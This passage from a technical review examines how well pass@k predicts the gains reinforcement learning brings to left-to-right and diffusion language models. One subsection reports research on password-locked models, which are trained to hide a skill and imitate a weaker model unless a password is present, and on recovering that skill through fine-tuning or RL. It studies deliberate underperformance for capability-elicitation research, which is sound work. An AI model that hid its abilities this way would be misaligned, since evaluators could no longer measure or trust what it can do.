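A similar problem limited the tempered confidence threshold of Olausson and colleagues, which levelled off below left-to-right generation under majority vote. Final answers to each question consistently varied more with the tempered threshold, especially on GSM8K, and in some cases the correct answer no longer dominated.

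The tempered threshold did best when a reward model picked the answer instead, but this was partly due to the reward model, AceMath-7B, which was trained specifically for mathematics. The plain threshold also beat left-to-right generation and often did about as well as the tempered one, even though its pass@k was lower. Much of the gain in pass@k from tempering therefore didn't lead to higher accuracy.

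Voting is also less reliable when independent attempts make the same mistake. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* measured how well agreement between attempts separates correct answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For an 8-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar kinds of problems, the score was 0.87 without extended reasoning and 0.81 with it, because its wrong answers matched each other more often when it reasoned.

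### Search or skill

A sceptic could argue that pass@k measures search rather than skill. A program that typed random characters would eventually solve HumanEval with a perfect checker, but its success would be due to the checker.

Yue and colleagues reply that guesswork can't explain the solved problems at realistic values of $k$. Passing every unit test by guessing is almost impossible, yet the models they tested solved hard problems within 128 or 1,024 attempts. A rough calculation supports them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, choosing tokens uniformly at random would produce a particular ten-token line once in $10^{50}$ attempts on average. A model that produces that line once in 1,000 attempts must give almost every other line a much lower probability.

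This reply addresses pure chance, but a model can also solve a problem by combining skill with luck. Suppose it knows how to write a function except for five details, such as whether to use `<` or `<=`, and picks each at random from two options. It succeeds once in 32 attempts on average, so its pass@128 is 98%. A correct program passes strict tests, and reading it wouldn't reveal that the details were guesses. An evaluator could check by changing the task so that the other option becomes correct, for instance by replacing "at least" with "more than" in the prompt. A model that understands the detail will change its choice to match the new wording, while one that is guessing will still pick each option about half the time.

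### A short protocol

Before treating a higher pass@k as a sign of ability, an evaluator can run these checks on both settings being compared:

1. **Measure guessing.** Ask for the answer alone, without reasoning, at the same temperature and with the same number of attempts. Report this score next to pass@k for every $k$. For code, a trivial program that always returns the same value can serve as the baseline.
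2. **Use stronger tests.** Rescore the saved programs with HumanEval+ or similar tests, and compare the gain between settings as well as the scores.
3. **Read the rare successes.** For mathematics, read the correct attempts on problems solved less than 5% of the time, without knowing which setting produced them. With 128 attempts per problem, that is at most six solutions each. Count the problem only if at least one solution is sound.
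4. **Publish the success count for each problem.** Others can then calculate Cover@$\tau$ at any threshold. If a gain depends on problems with only one to three successes, draw a new batch of attempts for all the problems and see whether the gain remains.

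## Predicting the result of reinforcement learning from pass@k

If reinforcement learning can strengthen only solutions that the model already samples, the trained model should solve in one attempt only problems that the model could solve in many attempts before training. Gong and colleagues and Ni and colleagues both use pass@k to predict the result of training for this reason, and both cite a study of left-to-right models by Yue and colleagues.

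The rollouts are attempts at training problems, but researchers usually measure pass@k and final accuracy on test problems. Any gain on a test problem therefore comes from what the model learned on other problems. Pass@k on a test set is only a proxy for what the rollouts will contain, and experiments have to show how good it is.

### The evidence from left-to-right models

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, and versions that another team had trained with GRPO on problems from GSM8K and MATH. They gave every model the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled answers of up to 16,384 tokens at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

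The trained models scored higher than the base models at $k = 1$. The base models caught up as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them on all six mathematics tests. On one of these, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at $k = 128$. Two other trained models started with a lead of nearly 30% but also fell behind as $k$ rose. Tests of code and visual reasoning gave similar results.

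A model's pass@1 can't exceed its own pass@128. So if a trained model has a lower pass@128 than its base model, its pass@1 must also be below the base model's pass@128, as forecast. The forecast can also hold when the curves don't cross, because a trained model could beat its base model at every $k$ and still solve fewer problems in one attempt than the base model solves in 128.

To measure how close training came to the supposed limit, Yue and colleagues also subtracted the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. This difference, which they called the sampling efficiency gap, was large for all six training algorithms they tried, including GRPO, and varied little between them. So even if base-model pass@k is a true limit, these algorithms ended well below it.

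### How solid the crossover is

Neighbouring points on a pass@k curve are computed from the same attempts, so separate error bars at each $k$ aren't enough to show that two curves cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, counted a crossing only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some $k$ and clearly behind at a larger one, using a margin of error that covers the whole curve at once.

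Yang applied the test to nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, on 1,000 mathematics problems. The curves of all four crossed, but three of the crossings were within the margin of error. The fourth passed the test narrowly, and only without a correction for the number of models tested. The crossovers may still be real, because a test of this size can miss a real loss. For another of the nine models, Yang estimated that 1,000 problems with 256 attempts each gave only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the likely size.

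The limit on answer length also affects the result, because an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out in 31% of its attempts and its trained version in 12%. The two models' pass@k curves crossed with a limit of 32,000 tokens but not with 8,000. Most experiments on diffusion models cap answers at 256 or 512 tokens, so a comparison before and after training could have the same problem if training changes the length of the answers.

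Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit. The table shows the trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Clear crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

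Yang also trained one small model in four ways with GRPO and sampled up to 4,096 attempts per problem. All four versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. The crossover is therefore real for some models, but it doesn't always occur and is smaller than the early curves suggested.

Success rates before training also poorly predicted results on individual problems. The base model of ProRL-1.5B solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not once, a difference too large for sampling noise to explain.

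The effect of reinforcement learning may depend on how concentrated a model's wrong answers are. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 11% of the time on each of two problems. Its wrong answers are spread evenly over 20 alternatives on the first problem but are all the same on the second. If training squared every probability and rescaled, the correct answer would rise to 23% on the first problem and fall to 1.5% on the second. Yang found that the losses at large $k$ came from 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve, on which the trained model had settled on one repeated wrong answer. Two models with the same pass@k can therefore respond differently to training, so recording how concentrated their wrong answers are is useful.

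*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such losses. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) It treats training as changing how often a model uses each of several strategies, with the same mix for every problem. Suppose 80% of problems can be solved only with strategy A and the other 20% only with strategy B, and the model uses each strategy half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. If training makes it use A 99% of the time, pass@1 rises to 79% but pass@10 falls to 82%. The paper proves that once strategies specialize in this way, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. A model that learned to match its strategy to the problem could avoid this trade-off.

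### What a group of rollouts contains

Pass@128 and pass@1,024 include successes that will almost never occur during training. GRPO compares rollouts within small groups. Gong and colleagues used 10 rollouts per group, and Ni and colleagues used 16. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeds.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
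| 10% | 65% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 18% | 28% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 8% | 47% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 12% | 64% |

A problem that the model solves 2% of the time almost always counts as solved at $k = 1{,}024$, but 72% of groups of 16 contain no success. With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO learns nothing from such a group, or from one in which every rollout succeeds. For a problem with success rate $p$ and a group of $G$ rollouts, the chance of a group that teaches something is

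$$P(\text{mixed rewards}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

At $G = 16$, this is 28% for a success rate of 2% and also for one of 98%.

Repeated passes through the training problems help, but slowly. A problem with a success rate of 0.1% needs 693 rollouts, or about 43 groups of 16, for a 50% chance of at least one success. Gong and colleagues made only one pass through the problems in their main run.

When a rare success does appear, GRPO gives it a high score. A lone success in a group of 16 scores +3.9, compared with +1 for each success in a group where half succeed. But the high score doesn't make up for the rarity. On average, the total score of the successful rollouts in a group is over 100 times as large for a problem with a 50% success rate as for one with a 0.1% success rate.

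*AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training rule meant to correct this imbalance. The rule limits how much training reinforces solutions the model already finds often, and it adds a fixed penalty to every failure. This penalty lowers the probability of failed answers even when every rollout in a group fails. The paper reports better pass@k on five mathematics tests. So although GRPO gets no training signal from a group of identical rewards, other reinforcement learning methods can.

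Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* that raising the number of rollouts per group, which may seem a simpler remedy, didn't change the final result for their left-to-right model with 1 billion parameters. This may be because the model learns mostly from problems of medium difficulty, where small groups already contain both successes and failures, and then gets better at harder ones too. If so, the table understates the chance of improving on hard problems, since their success rates may rise before the model has solved any of them in training.

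### Training DiffuCoder

Gong and colleagues sampled DiffuCoder's rollouts at a temperature of 1.2, a setting that had raised its pass@10. Because the model can generate tokens in any order, they had to estimate the token probabilities that GRPO needs.

An earlier method, d1, estimates these probabilities by masking the whole answer and running the network once. This takes little compute, but it scores every token as if the rest of the answer were blank. In the line `return sum(xs) / len(xs)`, for example, the probability of `sum` wouldn't depend on `len`.

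Gong and colleagues' method, coupled-GRPO, adds two forward passes. One hides a random part of the answer and the other hides the rest, so the network predicts every token once with some of the surrounding text in view. For example, it might predict `sum` with `len` visible in the first pass, then `len` with `sum` visible in the second. The method combines these predictions with those from the blank answer.

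With two independent masks, a token would have a one in four chance of staying visible in both passes, and neither would then give an estimate for it. Gong and colleagues prove that complementary masks always give a less noisy estimate. Let $g$ be a token's score from one pass, which is zero if the token is visible, and let $v > 0$ be its average. One of the two scores in a pair is always zero, so their product is zero and their covariance is $0 - v^2$. The variance of the average over a pair is then

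$$\frac{\text{Var}(g) - v^2}{2}$$

instead of $\text{Var}(g)/2$ for independent masks.

The instruction-tuned DiffuCoder was trained on 21,000 hard programming problems. The table shows its single-attempt scores, in percent, and those of variants with one part of the method changed. "Leave-one-out" compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

| Version | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
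|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.0 | 65.2 | 75.1 | 61.9 |
| Coupled-GRPO, one pass through the data | 73.2 | 68.3 | 78.6 | 67.5 |
| Coupled-GRPO, two passes | 70.1 | 65.2 | 79.1 | 65.3 |
| Coupled-GRPO, leave-one-out | 70.7 | 62.2 | 79.6 | 68.5 |
| Two independent masks | 68.9 | 62.8 | 78.3 | 66.4 |
| Blank answer only | 66.5 | 59.1 | 77.0 | 65.1 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 86.0% of HumanEval (141 problems) within ten attempts at a temperature of 1.2. Training raised its single-attempt score from 72.0% (118 problems) to 73.2% (120 problems), a gain of 2 problems out of the 23-problem gap between one attempt and ten. On the stricter HumanEval+, the gain was 5 problems out of a gap of 26. The gains on MBPP and MBPP+ are larger.

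All the trained versions started from the same model, with the same pass@10. On HumanEval, their final scores ranged from 5.5 points below the starting score to 1.2 points above it. On that benchmark, the method of estimating probabilities mattered more than the successes available in the rollouts. On MBPP, every version improved by 1.9 to 4.5 points, so even a poor estimate allowed some learning.

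HumanEval may be a bad match for the training problems, which could explain the weak HumanEval result without involving diffusion. Gong and colleagues also used GRPO on a left-to-right model, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder, and its score fell from 82.9% to 80.5% on HumanEval but rose from 80.1% to 84.4% on MBPP.

A gain of two problems is too small to distinguish from noise, and Gong and colleagues picked each model's best score from three temperatures. Their experiment was short, at 40 hours on eight GPUs, so the small gain doesn't show that most of the 23 problems were out of reach. But the second pass through the data lowered the HumanEval and MBPP+ scores while raising the MBPP score, which gives little reason to expect much more from the same training method.

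The rewards also differ from what pass@10 measures, because a program earned partial credit for the share of test cases it passed and for valid formatting. A group with no fully correct program could still have mixed rewards. Pass@10 therefore understates how often the model can learn from a group, but from groups like these it may only learn to write incorrect programs that pass more tests or have valid formatting.

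This work's most direct support for the forecast comes from comparing rollout temperatures. The model had a higher pass@10 at a temperature of 1.2 than at 1.0, and training went better with rollouts at 1.2. The training comparison uses rewards during training, from one run at each temperature.

### Training in left-to-right order

Ni and colleagues instead gave up free order during training, because LLaDA had a higher pass@k when it wrote from left to right. Their method, JustGRPO, also makes the probability of a token easy to compute. The network is given the prompt and all the earlier tokens, with the rest masked, which is the same input it had when it wrote the token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability of the rollout, so standard GRPO needs no changes.

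LLaDA was trained for 125 steps with rollouts at a temperature of 1.0. It was then tested with greedy decoding and low-confidence remasking in blocks of 32, so it could again choose its generation order. The next table compares the results with LLaDA's scores before training, in percent. The last column shows the share of the gap between the first two columns that training closed.

| Test | One attempt, before | 128 attempts left to right, before | One attempt, after | Gap closed |
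|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 99.0 | 89.1 | 51% |
| MATH-500 | 30.4 | 75.6 | 45.1 | 33% |
| MBPP | 40.7 | 78.7 | 52.4 | 31% |
| HumanEval | 40.5 | 83.0 | 49.4 | 21% |

The scores before training come from sampling at a temperature of 0.6, so the shares are approximate. In every case the trained model stayed well below the earlier pass@128, consistent with the forecast. But pass@128 was a poor predictor of how much the model would improve. Before training, LLaDA solved more of HumanEval than of MATH-500 or MBPP within 128 attempts, yet it gained the least on HumanEval. Ni and colleagues trained on problems from the same source as each test for mathematics, but used a separate collection for code, so the match between training and test problems may have mattered more than pass@128.

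Their random-order experiment is a stronger test. They used a single random order of positions throughout training and left everything else unchanged. GSM8K accuracy reached only 82.2%, compared with 89.1% for left-to-right training. Pass@128 would not have predicted this gap, since before training LLaDA solved 97.5% of GSM8K within 128 attempts in random order and 99.0% from left to right. The pass@1 scores, 43.3% and 78.0%, predicted it better.

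Several things could explain the shortfall. Text written in random order is often broken, so even its successes may be poor examples to learn from. Training in random order also gives the model little practice with the order used in the test, where low-confidence remasking keeps LLaDA fairly close to left-to-right. A single random order could also have been an unlucky choice, and it isn't quite the same as the fresh random orders used for the pass@128 score.

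Attributing JustGRPO's success to higher pass@k would require a run that differed only in using free-order rollouts. No such run exists, because computing the exact probability of a free-order rollout takes too much computation. The closest comparison is with three earlier methods that keep free order and approximate the probability. Ni and colleagues retrained them with matching settings and got 83.8% (d1), 84.7% (ESPO) and 86.9% (SPG) on GSM8K. JustGRPO beat all three, but it differs from them in both the rollouts and the probabilities. The random-order run also used exact probabilities and did worse than all three, so exact probabilities alone aren't enough to beat these methods.

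### Equal training time

Left-to-right rollouts are slow because they need one forward pass per token. Olausson and colleagues therefore compared rollout samplers over a fixed training time of 72 hours on four GPUs. They trained LLaDA on mathematics using left-to-right rollouts, a plain confidence threshold, and their tempered threshold, which adds randomness to the choice of position. All three used d1's probability estimate, which takes little compute.

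On GSM8K, the run with the tempered threshold completed about 44,000 training steps, compared with 21,000 for left-to-right order. Its rollouts earned lower rewards on average, but the rewards varied more within each group than with either of the other samplers. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so the tempered threshold should have provided the most training signal.

By the end of training, the models trained with either threshold did better than the one trained from left to right. But the tempered threshold often only matched the plain one, even though before training it had solved more problems with the same number of forward passes. Olausson and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

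Group size may be part of the reason. The advantage of the tempered threshold was clearest with 64 or more attempts per problem, and groups of 10 or 16 rollouts would contain few of the additional solutions. Training could also have failed to use some of the variety because of the blank-answer estimate, which did worst of all the variants in DiffuCoder's training. Repeating the experiment with coupled-GRPO's estimate would test this.

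The result is compatible with the success of JustGRPO. Ni and colleagues used exact probabilities, whereas d1 only estimates them, even when the rollouts are left to right. They also measured training time and found that JustGRPO matched ESPO's best GSM8K accuracy in about the same time and then kept improving. A faster version, which computes probability ratios only at the quarter of positions with the highest entropy, reached similar accuracy sooner. The best rollout order for a given budget may therefore depend on how the algorithm estimates probabilities.

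### How well pass@k predicts results across many models

A few training runs can't show how reliable a forecast is. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, ran a much larger test on left-to-right models. They fine-tuned each model on worked mathematics solutions in many ways, measured pass@1 and pass@64, and then trained every version with GRPO. The result to be predicted was the average pass@1 on seven mathematics tests after GRPO.

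They used two measures of prediction. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the versions have the same ranking before and after reinforcement learning. $R^2$ measures how well a straight line fitted to half the versions predicts the final scores of the other half, and 1 is a perfect prediction.

| What differed between versions | Model | Rank correlation: pass@1 | Rank correlation: pass@64 | R²: pass@1 | R²: pass@64 |
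|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and repetition of data | Llama-3 8B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Amount and repetition of data | Mistral-NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Choice of examples | Llama-3 8B | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo 12B | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

Pass@64 was a better predictor than pass@1 throughout. Pass@1 was misleading when a version had been trained on the same examples many times, or only on short ones, because this raised its pass@1 immediately but left less to gain from reinforcement learning. The weakest result for pass@64 was the $R^2$ of 0.57 for Mistral, which also varied a lot depending on which versions were used to fit the line.

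These figures show that pass@k can rank versions of one model that go through the same training, which is a narrower use than treating it as a ceiling. To predict a score, Kang and colleagues first had to train some of the versions so that they could fit the line. Ranking was not useful for a third model, Qwen3-4B, because its versions ended at nearly the same accuracy whatever fine-tuning they had received. All the tests were in mathematics, and all the training used GRPO.

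The choice of $k$ can reverse the forecast. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) followed five checkpoints of a Qwen model, with three random seeds each, and compared their scores before GRPO with the best pass@10 they reached during it. The rank correlation was −0.74 for pass@1, −0.47 for pass@10 and +0.60 for pass@64. The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 before GRPO was the worst one to train. The exact correlations are uncertain with only five checkpoints, but they are a reason not to rely on pass@10 alone, and DiffuCoder's curves stop at $k=10$.

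Pass@64 predicts better than pass@10 even though groups have only 10 or 16 rollouts, possibly because a problem can appear in several groups. Kang and colleagues went through their training problems three times, which with groups of 16 would give each problem 48 rollouts. The total number of rollouts per problem may therefore be a better guide to the right $k$ than the size of one group.

Bansal and colleagues looked at models at an earlier stage, applying reinforcement learning to each checkpoint they had saved while training a model from scratch. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. This is weaker evidence, since later checkpoints had seen more text and would probably have done better on any measure. They also found that some of the earliest checkpoints improved with one random seed but not with another. Pass@k measured beforehand could not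 have predicted this difference, because the runs started from the same checkpoint.

All these correlation studies use left-to-right models. A similar study of diffusion models would need to treat the sampler as part of the starting point, since pass@k depends on it. Such a study could measure pass@k on the training problems with several rollout samplers, train the same model with each, and keep the probability estimate and the final test fixed.

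Measuring pass@k on a sample of the training problems takes little time compared with training. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which deals with electronic health records, uses pass@k to decide whether a model needs worked examples before reinforcement learning. For matching patients to clinical trials, computing pass@12 on 300 training examples took about an hour, while training took more than seven hours to reach its best result. For tasks with few possible labels, the paper adjusts pass@k to account for guessing.

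## Abilities that training brings out and sampling does not show

A low pass@k can also mislead in the other direction, if an evaluator takes it as proof that no training could teach the model the task. Suppose a model fails a problem in all $n$ independent attempts. With a true success rate of $s$, this happens with probability $(1-s)^n$, so the highest rate that would still produce it 5% of the time is

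$$s_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The success rate could still be as high as 4.6% after 64 failures and 0.29% after 1,024. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 8,192 failures, after which the rate could still be as high as 0.037%.

The bound holds for one prompt, sampler, answer length and set of tools. Changing any of these can make a large difference, even with the same weights. In Ni and colleagues' tests, LLaDA solved 35 HumanEval problems only when it wrote from left to right. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B questions that require looking up two facts in turn. Within 64 attempts, the model answered 3% of them from memory and 67% when each attempt could include one search.

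The bound also covers only the problems the evaluator tested. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from, but they can come from other, easier problems. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples, doesn't need the model to succeed at all.

### Skills hidden behind a password

To test whether training can recover a skill that a model doesn't show, it helps to know that the model has it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore hid skills deliberately in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

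On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred examples. Training on one branch of mathematics also recovered performance on the others. One example can hardly teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning must have brought out an ability the model already had.

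Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the programming skill but did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so weak at mathematics that training rarely found correct solutions to reward. A few demonstrations revealed far more of this locked model's skill than its own attempts did. Greenblatt and colleagues scored single greedy answers rather than pass@k, so it's unknown how many attempts would have exposed the skill.

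Abilities that are hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover, because the locking was itself a form of fine-tuning, which further fine-tuning might easily undo. In a simpler task, small models that learned the locked behaviour from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. Lower-quality demonstrations, from the weaker model Llama-7B, often left the locked models well below their hidden performance, however many Greenblatt and colleagues used.

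### Combining skills the model already has

A password-locked model can already perform the whole task. A model that has learned each part but never puts the parts together is harder to evaluate.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model individual functions that transform strings, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined them. The model learned to handle combinations it hadn't seen, including longer ones than those in training. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's individual operations. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data had none of these effects.

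Later experiments show that this doesn't always work. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 41720 gives 17204 and then 47204. Qu taught three small models both operations until they performed each one almost perfectly, gave some versions a few worked examples of combined problems, and then trained all versions with the same GRPO procedure. The table shows pass@64 on 150 combined problems before and after GRPO, in percent.

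| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 → 0 | 18 → 48 | 89 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 → 0 | 7 → 32 | 53 → 97 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 → 50 | 63 → 99 | 99 → 100 |

Without combined examples, all three models started with a pass@64 of zero, but Gemma reached 50%. Qu looked for the cause afterwards and found that Gemma could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, there was about a 64% chance that all 9,600 attempts on the test problems would fail. Gemma's initial score of zero was therefore due as much to the small size of the test as to the model's limits.

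*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a failure like that of the two Qwen models, in a task that chains algebra problems together. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped only if the model had first seen worked examples of two-problem chains. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. Differences in how often the models could solve a combined problem before training might explain the tension, as they do for Gemma.

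The choice of training problems matters as well. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each to above 69%. The training contained no problems that combined skills, and the models still failed at most problems requiring two together. Yuan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on individual functions alone didn't teach a model to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks improves the individual skills too.

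*Composition-RL* (2026) tested the idea on ordinary mathematics problems, joined so that the answer to one became an input to the next. Training on joined pairs instead of single problems raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 46% to 74%. The training started from a model with a fair success rate, so the result isn't evidence about tasks on which sampling finds no correct answers.

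Testing each part of a task separately may also fail to predict such gains. In Qu's results, some models trained on G only inside combined problems could use it there, but almost never performed it correctly when the prompt asked for G alone.

### Learning a shorter method

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) traces how a model came to solve problems it had never solved before. The model was a small transformer trained from scratch to rewrite strings, one rule at a time. With the rules "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a", for example, it would turn `bae` into `bc` and then into `a`. The harder problems needed so many steps that the full working didn't fit into the 256 tokens allowed.

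Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning on only the three easier levels, it solved problems at both of the hardest levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several steps into one, such as turning `bae` directly into `a`. The original training data contained no merged steps, so this method was new.

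The same thing happened on a smaller scale when Qwen3-4B was trained to simplify logic circuits. After a first stage of training on worked examples, it rarely solved the problems that were too long for the token limit, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty. All of these solutions used at least one valid merged step.

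In both experiments, the token limit contributed to the initial failures. With more tokens, the untrained models might have solved some of the problems step by step. Their failure to solve these problems in 1,024 attempts therefore partly reflects the limit on answer length, though that limit doesn't explain away the new shortcuts.

### What pre-training has to supply

Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, determines which component skills a model has available. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled this stage completely in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied GRPO to problems of various lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

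On problems of 2 to 10 operations, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on both of these longer ranges, by up to 42 points. Training only on much harder problems didn't bring the same gains, presumably because the model solved too few of them to earn rewards.

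In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the setting of the problems, as in replacing the animals in a zoo with the teachers in a school. They varied how many problems from the new setting appeared in pre-training, using only the simplest ones, with two operations. When these made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to the new setting. At 1% it succeeded, even for problems with 20 operations, and raised pass@128 by up to 60 points.

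Zhang and colleagues suggest this explains why studies disagree about what reinforcement learning can add. Standard mathematics and programming benchmarks test material that pre-training has already covered well. In a blog post on their string experiments, Yuan and colleagues similarly argue that the negative findings hold only where the base model already has a decent pass@k. That would include the tests on which Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up with trained ones.

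### Agents that can search

Zhai and colleagues looked for new abilities in a model that can use a search tool over several turns. They extended pass@k to PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, with up to $T$ rounds of tool use each. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions, once with GRPO and once with supervised fine-tuning on expert searches, then tested each version on 100 problems of three kinds. The table shows how many problems each version solved within 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of search where the tool was available.

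| Problems | Base model | After GRPO | Gained / lost through GRPO | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 / 3 | 89 |
| Two separate facts | 82 | 86 | 5 / 1 | 85 |
| Two facts, the second depending on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 / 1 | 73 |

The last row covers questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the model has to find the director before it can search for the nationality. GRPO lowered pass@1 on these questions from 36.3% to 33.5% but raised pass@64 by 4 points. Zhai and colleagues conclude that GRPO widened the set of questions the model can answer. They found no such effect on mathematics, which the training didn't include.

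The numbers are too small to support this firmly. A problem that the base model failed 64 times could still have a success rate of 4.6%. In the mathematics row, three problems were gained and three were lost, so changes of this size can occur without any overall gain. If each of the six changes in the last row were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur 22% of the time.

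The difference between the training methods is clearer. Of the dependent questions, the GRPO version alone solved nine and the fine-tuned version alone solved one, a split that would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Both versions were trained on the same 200 questions, so the abilities an evaluator sees after training depend on the method as well as the model.

### Gains that shrink with more attempts

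Many abilities that seem new after training might also appear in the base model if it had enough attempts or a better prompt. The debate over ProRL, a long GRPO training programme that Mingjie Liu and colleagues published in 2025, is a good test of this. They argued that prolonged reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. To keep the model exploring, they took measures such as periodically resetting the reference model, which limits how far training can drift.

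Wu and colleagues, including four of ProRL's authors, compared ProRL's models with their 1.5-billion-parameter base model using up to 16,384 attempts per problem. Some of the gains disappeared as the number of attempts grew. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of the problems in one attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the base model 40%.

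Other gains remained at the largest number of attempts, where ProRL still led on one-dimensional pattern puzzles, a planning task called boxnet, and colouring graphs with 20 vertices. Wu and colleagues also corrected for differences in answer format. For example, they accepted pattern answers without the required spaces, so the base model wouldn't fail just because of formatting. This removes one simple explanation for the gains, but it's a weaker test than searching for better prompts.

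Across all their tests, the second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that the base model did not, and failed 175 that the base model solved. Some problems near the limit of detection will switch between solved and unsolved by chance. Some of the losses may also have been lucky guesses by the base model. Dragoi and colleagues found that a base model's lead at large $k$ on unfamiliar probability problems depended on very rare successes. Its coverage dropped sharply once they required just 2.5% of the attempts at a problem to be correct.

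The evidence for new abilities is therefore strongest for the tasks where ProRL stayed ahead, the merged steps that Abdulsalam and colleagues could inspect, and Zhang and colleagues' longer problems. Zhang and colleagues' comparison used only 128 attempts, so the base model might still catch up on some of those problems. However, guessing is an unlikely explanation because every step was checked.

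Supervised fine-tuning can also help a model solve problems that it misses after reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method related to GRPO. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the base model solved 63% within 256 attempts. The supervised fine-tuned version solved 67% and the DAPO version 55%.

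### Estimating a ceiling for a diffusion model

All these experiments used left-to-right models. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to diffusion models too, and *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (2026) compares several methods on LLaDA and Dream. To test whether training takes a diffusion model beyond its ceiling, researchers would also need to sample at large $k$ before and after training, with more than one sampler.

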